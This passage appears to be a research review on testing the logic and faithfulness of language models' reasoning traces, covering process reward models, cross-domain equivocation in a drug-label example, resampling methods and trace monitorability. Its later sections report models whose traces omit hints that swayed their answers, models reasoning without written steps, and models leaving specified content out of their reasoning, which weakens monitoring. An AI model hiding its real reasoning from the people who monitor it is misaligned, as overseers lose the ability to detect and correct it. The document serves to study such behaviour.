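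A developer could avoid the search for links by training the model to state them. Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, train models to number each step and list the numbers of the steps it came from, much as in Ling and colleagues' earlier format. A program can then read the links. But the training rewards depend on the shape of the graph and on the final answer. One reward requires a path from the starting facts to the answer, and a path through the Canberra inference would meet that requirement. So a tester would still have to check each step against the steps it cites.

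### Should a corrected error count against a trace?

If a model makes two unjustified inferences in a trace and later withdraws both, its final argument may no longer depend on them. That is a good reason to let the trace pass.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) judge whole solutions, counting a step as wrong if it builds on a mistake but right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach without errors. They tested three existing process reward models on solutions that all ended in the right answer. The models accepted 98%, 79% and 93% of the solutions in which every step was correct, but 88%, 27% and 59% of those containing mistakes that were later corrected. Anyone who used the second or third model to select training examples would throw away many solutions in which a model had caught its own mistake.

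There is also a good reason to count errors that the model later corrects. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that whether a step is correct doesn't depend on what the model writes next. They mainly criticize Monte Carlo labeling, which can give a wrong step a high score because the model tends to recover from it. They use a judge model to find continuations that explicitly correct the step, and count those as failures even if they reach the right answer. This raised the F1 score of one set of automatic labels, measured against human labels, from 0.52 to 0.69.

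The two positions are closer than they seem, because Yang and colleagues also label the original mistake as wrong and object only to counting it against the later steps or the whole solution. A reader who wants to rely on the final answer needs to know whether the argument left after corrections is good. Someone deciding how far to trust a model's stated inferences should also count the withdrawn ones, since the model might not correct its next mistake. So should anyone who acts on a trace while the model is still writing it.

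*The Weakest Link Tells It All* outlines a way to test only the surviving argument. After each step, a program would update a graph of the reasoning, delete whatever the model had retracted and score what was left. A drop in the risk of error after a step would suggest that the step had repaired something. The paper doesn't test this method, which would depend on finding the graph's edges accurately.

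Corrections can also be incomplete. Suppose the museum trace had continued after line 2 with "So someone on the 16:20 bus can still get in." Lines 3 and 4 correct the time of last entry but don't mention that bus. The claim about the bus has lost its support, but a program that deleted only what the model explicitly retracted would keep it.

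## Reasoning that crosses from one domain to another

The museum trace needs only clock times and common sense. Many practical questions need several fields at once, and a trace can pass from one to another at a single "so". Here is an invented trace about a drug label:

1. In a trial, 30 of 1,000 patients on the drug had an irregular heartbeat, against 20 of 1,000 on placebo.
2. So the drug raises the risk by half.
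3. So the risk is significant.
4. The statute requires a warning for any significant risk.
5. So the label must carry a warning.

The trace begins in statistics and ends in law, and the word "significant" carries it across.

### What changes at the boundary

In statistics, a difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. The risk ratio here is 30/1,000 divided by 20/1,000, or 1.5. The usual formula for a 95% interval works on logarithms:

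ln 1.5 ± 1.96 × √(1/30 − 1/1,000 + 1/20 − 1/1,000)

Converting this back gives an interval of about 0.86 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, the ratio that would mean no effect, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Step 2 is also too strong. Patients on the drug had the problem 1.5 times as often, but the trial is compatible with anything from a 14% fall in risk to more than a doubling.

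That doesn't make the risk unimportant. The best estimate is one extra case per 100 patients, and a doctor might call that significant if the irregular heartbeat is dangerous. The statute could mean something else again. The fields also differ in how much support they require and in what a writer may leave out:

| | Statistics | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Significant" means | unlikely to be chance alone | serious enough to matter to patients | whatever the statute and the courts take it to mean |
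| Usual support | a threshold chosen in advance | a judgment on all the evidence, including the cost of waiting | facts that meet the rule's conditions |
| Often unstated | the formula for the interval | which irregular heartbeats are dangerous | how courts have read the word |

Logicians call a change of meaning within an argument equivocation. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of fallacies, gives the example of "law" in its legal and physical senses. *MAFALDA* (2023), an earlier benchmark, describes equivocation as using a term with one meaning in one premise and a different meaning in another, and lists it as having no logical form of its own. In step 5, the argument is valid if "significant" means the same in steps 3 and 4 and invalid if it doesn't, but the words are the same in both cases, so a tester can't tell which it is from the wording alone.

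Two domains can use the same words but require different standards of support. US rules require prescription drug labels to warn of a clinically significant hazard once there is reasonable evidence of a causal association, even without definite proof. A result that a statistician would call inconclusive might therefore count towards a legal duty to warn. The conclusion of the drug trace could be right, but the trace would need to include an argument based on the legal standard.

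An inference can also meet one standard and fail another. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) describes a dataset of 200 inferences, 20 for each of ten patterns, with separate labels for whether people would accept the inference in everyday contexts and whether it is formally valid. In a well-known example of the difference, most people accept "You may have tea or coffee, so you may have tea," but the inference isn't valid in standard logics of permission.

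Researchers build such standards into their checkers. In *FaithMed* (2026), a judge model scores steps on five activities from evidence-based medicine: ask, acquire, appraise, apply and assess. It scores a search on how it acquires evidence, and a step that follows the search on how it appraises and applies that evidence. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks answers to questions that draw on several documents, and accepts a step only if the supplied passages support it. A true statement from general knowledge fails this check, although a mathematician could often use one without a citation. Kwon and colleagues also found no fully supported path to the answer for 3% to 14% of the datasets' own questions, depending on the dataset.

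This makes unstated premises harder to judge. The looser standard of entailment assumes a typical reader, and the drug trace has no typical reader. A statistician would supply the premise about the interval but miss the one about case law, and a lawyer might do the opposite.

### The drug trace under four tests

What follows is analysis, not experimental results. It describes what each kind of test could catch or miss in this trace.

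An entailment classifier would probably pass step 5. Its premises are that the risk is significant and that any significant risk requires a warning, and neither sentence shows that "significant" has changed meaning. The result for step 3 is harder to predict. A good classifier should label it neutral, but "raises the risk by half" sounds large, and many readers would infer that the risk is significant. The classifier would have to calculate the interval from step 1 to find that step 3 is false in the statistical sense, and a small model trained on captions probably couldn't do that.

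Replacing each "significant" with its definition would help expose the flaw in step 5. Step 3 then becomes the claim that chance alone would rarely produce the difference, and step 4 becomes a requirement to warn of any risk that would matter to a reasonable patient. A classifier has a fair chance of detecting the gap between the two. Replacing familiar names with invented ones exposed the Canberra inference, but it wouldn't help here because step 5 would look just as valid with the same made-up word in both premises.

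An argument map could catch the problem one step earlier. Under the rabbit rule, "significant" in step 3 needs a source, because step 2 doesn't contain it. The mapmaker might add the premise "Any increase of half is significant", which can be tested. In the statistical sense it is false, because significance also depends on the number of patients. With 10,000 patients in each group and the same rates, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the interval would be about 1.26 to 1.79 and the result would be significant. "Significant" in step 5 passes the rule because the word appears in both premises. The map puts those premises side by side, though, so a reader who knows both fields may notice the problem.

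For a solver, everything depends on the translation. With one symbol for "significant", step 5 is valid:

- Significant(risk)
- ∀x: Significant(x) → NeedsWarning(x)
- So NeedsWarning(risk)

If the statistical and legal senses have separate symbols, the conclusion no longer follows, and the solver can return a counterexample in which a risk is statistically but not legally significant. VeriCoT's reuse of symbols is normally sensible, but here it would hide the fault. If someone also supplied the interval and defined statistical significance as having an interval that excludes 1, the solver would show that step 3 contradicts the data.

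A program that adds premises could still make the bad link valid by adding "Any statistically significant risk is legally significant." The premise would at least be explicit, so a lawyer could check it against the statute. This doesn't help if a judge model accepts the premise as common sense.

A judge model has the best chance of catching all of this, because it may have some knowledge of statistics, medicine and law, and it can calculate the interval. It could also miss all of it, because the conclusion is cautious and believable, and belief bias makes such conclusions easier to accept. Showing the judge only a step's stated premises helped in the experiments by Ling and colleagues, but it could hurt here, because a judge that sees only steps 3 and 4 can't tell that "significant" came from a trial. A tester could show it the whole trace and ask what each key term means at each use. A list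 of questions for each field would also help, like the critical questions attached to argument schemes.

### Step scores outside mathematics

A method's performance in one field is a poor guide to its performance in another. VeriCoT passed far more traces on logic puzzles than on tax cases, and LCoT-GV was better at predicting correct answers in programming than in competition mathematics. The most systematic evidence concerns process reward models, most of which were trained on mathematics.

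Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested several of these models on college-level multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question. The baseline was the most common answer. In the comparison, each solution's vote counted in proportion to the score of its worst step. If the scores carry useful information, the weighted vote should be right more often. The researchers then trained their own model, VersaPRM, on solutions from all 14 subjects. The last two columns show gains over the baseline in percentage points:

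| Subject | Unweighted vote | Qwen mathematics model | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +4.80 | +6.47 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +2.00 | +7.46 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.35 | +7.93 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +0.31 | +4.62 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.34 | +4.30 |
| Health | 63.4% | +0.14 | +2.14 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.20 | +1.47 |

(The paper's abstract gives the Qwen model a gain of 1.3 in law, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to another model.)

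Training on varied subjects clearly helped. A version trained on a random sample of all subjects also beat one trained on the same amount of mathematics alone, even at mathematics. But these gains were in using the scores to pick out right answers, and they don't show how well the scores identify justified inferences. Even with VersaPRM, the vote was wrong on more than half of the law questions.

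The training labels are also rough. A larger Llama model marked the first bad step in each solution, counting false, irrelevant and hard-to-verify steps all as bad. Zeng and colleagues checked solutions to 30 questions by hand and estimate that about 75% of solutions are labeled correctly. The labeling model's instructions included the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps. When the researchers removed both, the model's agreement with their own judgments on supposedly correct solutions fell from 83% to 7%.

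*ContextPRM* (2025) comes closer to testing the links between steps. It trains a model to judge the transition from one step to the next, given only the question and those two steps. In nine subjects far from mathematics, the model improved on the unweighted vote by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM. Training on philosophy or psychology alone carried over to other subjects better than training on history or physics alone.

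In one of the paper's examples, a solution falsely states that the breakdown of fatty acids requires biotin, then concludes "Therefore, biotin is essential". ContextPRM gave the false statement a score of 0.01 and the "therefore" a score of 1.00, which is the desired result when testing inferences. But its training labels still combine factual errors with bad inferences, so it can't be expected to distinguish the two reliably. It would also be unreliable on step 5 of the drug trace, because its input would include the statute in step 4 but not the claim in step 3.

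Other results show that scores are still low. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* reports that a strong mathematics model, scored from 0 to 100 on finding the first wrong step, reached 55.5 in mathematics but only 23.5 in medicine, 22.8 in biology and 19.0 in logic. Extra training on planning puzzles, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, raised its average outside mathematics from 28.2 to 31.8. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), training on 20,000 symbolic reasoning examples raised a model's score on mathematics from 4.1 to 19.2, which is a real gain but still too low to be usable. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports that a model trained on the VersaPRM step labels reached only 49.45 on such data, though about a quarter of the labels are wrong, which may partly explain the low score.

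Scoring steps may not be the best way to choose answers outside mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared step scorers with models that judge a whole solution, using the same base models and 14 subjects. In mathematics, the simple step scorer beat the simple whole-solution scorer. Across the 14 subjects, the two were about equal, and the best method was a model that wrote out a check of the whole solution before giving one verdict. The researchers attribute the step scorers' difficulties to noisy step labels and long solutions, in which false alarms add up and a scorer that stops at the first error misses later corrections. These results matter for choosing correct answers, but checking whether a particular step follows still requires a verdict on that step.

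### Scientific papers and climate arguments

Even within one field, a scientific paper moves between standards of support. In *ARCHE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to reconstruct the reasoning in the introductions of 70 *Nature Communications* articles, half in biology and half in the physical sciences. The models also received claims from the abstracts of the works cited. Each model had to build a tree of reasoning steps leading to the paper's central idea and label each step as deduction, induction or abduction, according to the pair of premises it combines. An abductive step, for example, combines a puzzling observation with knowledge that could explain it. A tester can use such labels to decide which standard to apply to each step.

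Three judge models voted on whether each step followed in the way its label claimed, and their joint verdict matched human annotations more than 88% of the time. On average, 28.3% of a model's steps were valid. Valid steps covered 51.4% of the paper's key concepts. The models that did best on one measure tended to give up something on the other:

| Model | Valid steps | Key concepts covered |
|---|---|---|
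| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 41.4% | 54.1% |
| o3 | 35.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.2% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 24.3% |

GPT-4o did badly on both, so the trade-off appears only among the stronger models. Ten models are also a small sample for estimating a trend, and all of them are now old. The low share of valid steps is partly due to formatting, because any step with a forbidden pair of labels counted as invalid regardless of its content. Overall, 33.1% of Grok 3's steps were valid, but when the researchers excluded badly formatted steps, the share was between 74% and 87%, depending on the type of inference.

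Arguments about climate change cross fields more often. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) had nine models fill in the missing steps in 276 cause-and-effect pairs from discussions on Reddit and X. One chain starts in economics and ends in atmospheric physics, going from rich countries to high waste generation, methane from landfills, greenhouse gases and climate change.

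The models produced 83,688 causal links. When asked whether each cause led to its effect, they accepted most of their own links, but also about half of the links when the researchers swapped cause and effect. Some reversed links are defensible, since melting ice causes warming and warming melts ice. Rewording the question from "Does A cause B?" to "Is B caused by A?" also changed many verdicts, especially on the reversed links.

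Allein and colleagues defend another reversal with an example in which "pollution" changes meaning. They explain that harm to trees causes pollution because soil erodes into rivers, and that pollution harms trees because dirty air damages them. Both claims are reasonable, but the first is about water pollution and the second is about air pollution. A trace that joined them into a loop would make the same mistake with "pollution" that the drug trace made with "significant".

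Ten communication students then judged 36 of the chains, with four students judging each chain. A majority accepted every link in 27 chains but disagreed with the models' verdict on 18. The paper describes the chains as confirmed by human evaluation, which overstates the result. Agreement between the students, corrected for chance, was only 0.084, so their votes are weak evidence for or against the chains. The students may have lacked a shared standard for how much a causal step can leave out.

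### Many domains are not the same as a link between them

Most of this evidence comes from running the same test in several fields. VersaPRM scores law and chemistry solutions separately. *BMMR* (2025) does the same with questions that include images, and reports lower step scores in natural science and engineering than in social science and health. A checker could do well in every subject on such a benchmark and still miss the shift in the drug trace, because a statistics question and a law question each use "significant" in only one sense.

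No public dataset seems to label links between domains as justified or unjustified. *XDomainBench* (2026) comes closest. It concerns scientific problems that combine disciplines, and criticizes well-known benchmarks for testing fields in isolation. But a model's success on a combined problem does not show whether a particular inference stated in its solution holds. *CrossTrace* (2026) offers 1,389 reasoning traces drawn from scientific work in several domains. A human check found that 676 of 678 steps were grounded in the source text, but this does not show whether one step follows from another. Li and colleagues list a test of generalization across domains as future work.

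Some existing questions contain such links. The example about Charlie's benefits goes from a birth year to an age to a legal entitlement. But VeriCoT's published pass rates are for whole traces, so they don't show how often the step into law failed.

A dataset could use matched pairs to isolate the problem. Suppose a larger trial finds a statistically significant increase in risk, and the trace's conclusion is that the label must carry a warning. In one version, the statute requires a warning for any statistically significant increase, and in the other, for any increase that would significantly affect a patient's decision. The conclusion follows only in the first version. A checker that just matched the word "significant" would accept both, so it would get half of the items right, no better than guessing. People from both statistics and law would need to write the items, since a statistician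 alone might not know which readings of the statute a court would accept.

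## Whether the model relied on the link it stated

The tests described so far judge a trace as an argument, whatever produced it. They don't show how the model reached its answer, because a model can settle on an answer first and then write a good argument for it. A model can also reach an answer through a bad inference and report that inference accurately. That gives four possible combinations:

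| | The model relied on the link | The model did not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | "The museum closes at 17:00 and last entry is an hour earlier, so last entry is at 16:00", from a model with no other way to know the time | "42 is 6 times 7, so 42 is even", from a model that has memorized that 42 is even |
| Unjustified | "Velm has a parliament building, so Velm is the capital", from a model with no other information about this invented city | "Canberra has a parliament building, so Canberra is the capital of Australia", from a model that learned the capital in training |

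The Velm line is a faithful trace because it reports what the answer depended on, even though its argument is bad. The line about 42 is a good argument but doesn't faithfully report what the answer depended on. A reader can't tell from the wording whether a line is faithful.

### Deleting and altering steps

A model relied on a step if changing that step would have changed what it wrote later. In the simplest experiments, researchers delete or alter a step, let the model continue, and compare the results.

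*Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) did this with 13 models. Each model received the first part of a correct solution to a school mathematics problem, either intact or damaged, and had to finish the solution. In one problem, Mona joins nine groups of four other players, and three of those players are repeats, so she meets 9 × 4 − 3 = 33 people. The damaged version states that 9 × 4 = 15. Wrong calculations like this one lowered accuracy by 50–60% in small models, but by much less in larger ones. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy by at most 6%.

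A right answer after such a change is hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the false step or noticed and corrected it. A wrong answer is more informative if it follows from the false step. A model that used the false product would answer 15 − 3 = 12, so a tester should look for 12 rather than any error. The solutions came from the dataset, so the experiment shows how models treat text they are given, not whether they rely on steps they wrote themselves.

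Deleting steps did less damage, lowering small models' performance by about 10%. In one problem, a weight bench holds 1,000 pounds and John, who weighs 250, wants to stay 20% below the limit. The trace calculates that 20% is 200 pounds, then skips to "Therefore, the answer is". A model that still answers 550 must have done two subtractions without writing them down, or memorized the problem in training.

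To test a link and not just a step, a tester should change the premise and see whether the conclusion changes to match. If the tester changes the museum's closing time to 18:00, the model should write that last entry is at 17:00. The tester has to change the closing time in the question as well, or the model can read the original there.

### Thought Anchors

Deleting a sentence leaves a gap that the model would never have produced. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model write a replacement. For each sentence in a trace, their method works like this:

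1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and have the model finish it 100 times.
2. Cut the trace just before the sentence, and have the model finish it another 100 times. It now writes a new sentence in that place.
3. Discard the runs from stage 2 in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one, according to a program that compares meanings.
4. Compare the final answers from the two sets of runs.

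The comparison uses a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = Σ p′(a) × ln(p′(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer *a* when the sentence is kept, p′(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it, and the sum is over all answers. Suppose 80% of runs end in 19 and 20% in 20 when the sentence is kept, and the shares change to 40% and 60% when it is replaced. The importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. The importance would be 0 if replacing the sentence didn't change the shares.

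Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. The traces averaged 144 sentences and covered ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt influenced the answer more than sentences in which it recalled a fact or did a calculation.

One question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by reasoning that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. Its chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily until sentence 13, where it started converting the number to decimal instead, and then rose sharply. The decimal value is 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. (The first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110, so it takes only three.)

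The older method of cutting off a trace and forcing an immediate answer doesn't show that sentence 13 is important, because the model hasn't done the conversion at that point. That method gives calculations the most importance.

These results make the two kinds of test hard to combine. A sentence like "Let me convert it to decimal" can determine the answer, but it has no premises and conclusion to check. A calculation can be a good inference and still score close to 0, because once the model has chosen the plan, it will do the calculation in nearly every run. The answer may therefore depend on a calculation even when its score is low.

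*Thought Branches* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It found that reasoning models often restate a removed idea a few sentences later, so it counts how many times the idea must be removed before it stops reappearing. It also measures how the answer changes when the idea is absent from the whole trace. These measurements would still miss an idea that the model used without writing it down.

A more basic objection is that resampling changes more than one step. Once sentence 13 changes, the model rewrites everything after it, and any of the new sentences may change the answer. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the method measures a sentence's total effect, direct and indirect. To isolate direct effects, they kept the text the same but blocked the model's attention to one sentence, so it couldn't draw on that sentence when predicting later words. They then measured how much its predictions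 for each later sentence changed.

The two methods agreed only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, but blocking attention also puts the model in conditions that did not occur in its training. Neither method deals well with a conclusion that has two reasons, each sufficient on its own.

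These measurements also don't show whether one claim supports another. If blocking attention to "Velm has a parliament building" made "Velm is the capital" much less likely, that would show that the model relied on the first claim, even though it doesn't justify the second. ReasoningFlow found that a step's measured influence was a poor guide to whether the trace presents it as a reason.

### What rewarding right answers does to a trace

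In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test whether the usual reward for right answers also teaches models to rely on what they write.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the trace. A program cuts the trace off after each of its *T* tokens (words or parts of words) and finds the probability, p_k, that the model would give its final answer at that point. It compares this with the probability given the full trace, p_T, and averages the differences:

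CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the model is as sure of its answer before the trace as after it, CIR is 0.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. A program deletes the answer from the trace, then gives the trace to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two replies match and 0 if they don't.

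Yu and colleagues note that SR is lenient, because a trace can score 1 with steps missing. SR also doesn't test links. With the answer deleted, the Canberra line reads "___ has a parliament building, so ___ is the capital of Australia." The second model is told not to use outside knowledge, but if it did, it would reply "Canberra" both times and the line would score 1.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. On 18 puzzles, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model had nearly settled its answer before writing anything. Both measures rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Another small model, trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions, as its trace.

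Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without any reasoning. On puzzles where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, it scored about 5 points higher on average than when trained with reasoning, but on the other puzzles it scored 18 points lower. This is the most convincing part of the study because it shows, independently of either measure, that the low-scoring traces weren't needed.

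Two changes to the training helped. On eight puzzles where both measures had been close to zero, the researchers first trained the model on worked solutions from a stronger model, without supervising the final answers:

| Worked solutions | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no worked solutions to as much as 63% with the larger sets. The other change was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both and left accuracy about the same.

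The problem doesn't always occur. On the hardest level of a set of competition problems, ordinary training raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. The models were small, with traces of at most 1,024 tokens, so the results don't show how often a leading model writes reasoning it doesn't need.

### Do traces mention what influenced the answer?

Another kind of experiment adds a hint to the question and checks whether the trace mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with and without hints pointing to an answer. The hints took forms such as metadata or a suggested answer that the model was invited to agree with. The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. Earlier research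 that Young follows had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

A trace that leaves out the hint may still contain a good argument. If the hint is right, the model can derive the hinted answer correctly, and the links in the trace will pass every test.

The exact percentages depend on what the researcher counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers written for the user. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer, but the gap may also arise because an answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out most of it.

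Models are also getting better at working without a written trace. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

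Other research is consistent with this. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out their reasoning has doubled roughly every year. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing it out as the underlying model gets better at predicting text.

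These results show what models can do without a trace, but a model that could solve a problem without one may still use the steps it writes. When a model could easily solve a problem without a trace, a good trace is weak evidence of how it got the answer. A good trace is stronger evidence when the problem would take an expert several days, since the model probably has to use its written steps to solve it.

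### What a justified link is worth

Checking links still helps a reader judge whether a conclusion is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Claude had found it. Mathematicians often guess a result before looking for a proof, which doesn't count against the proof.

This defense is strongest for valid arguments. If the premises are true and entail the conclusion, nothing the model left out can make the conclusion false. A diagnosis is different because new information can overturn it. Suppose a model settles on pneumonia because the user suggested it, then lists the fever, the cough and the shadow on the X-ray but omits a test result that points to something else. Each stated reason supports the diagnosis, but the model selected those reasons to fit it. When missing information could overturn a conclusion, a reader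 who knows that the model settled on it before giving reasons should search harder for that information.

There is also a strong case that we can learn little about the model from good links. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its internal states and treat the trace as a partial view of it. In some experiments Wang cites, a program could detect from those states whether an answer was correct before the model had written the relevant reasoning. In others, replacing the written steps with meaningless filler kept much of their benefit on some tasks, apparently because the filler gave the model more room to compute. Wang presents this view as a working hypothesis with exceptions, and accepts that a trace can be part of the reasoning when a task requires explicit steps.

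In practice, a trace matters to the extent that it helps predict the model's next answer. If a model follows hints and then finds arguments for them, a good argument for one answer is little help in predicting what the model will do when a later hint is wrong. A long record of justified links shows that the model can produce good arguments, but a model that reasoned its way to each answer could have the same record.

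So the right test depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants to use a proof needs to check its premises and links, and can ignore how the model reached it. Someone deciding whether to trust a model on new questions needs experiments that change the premises across many questions and test whether the answers change as they should.

A person watching for dangerous behavior needs the trace to mention what is driving the model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual monitoring setup, in which one AI system reviews another's actions and reasoning text. Whether the links are justified hardly matters for this kind of monitoring, because a plan to cause harm is a warning sign even if it is badly argued.

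A developer trying to correct a model's mistakes needs to test both whether a stated inference is justified and whether the model relied on it. If the model relied on a bad inference, correcting that inference should change the answers that depend on it. If the model didn't rely on it, training against it may only teach the model to write a better argument for the same answer.
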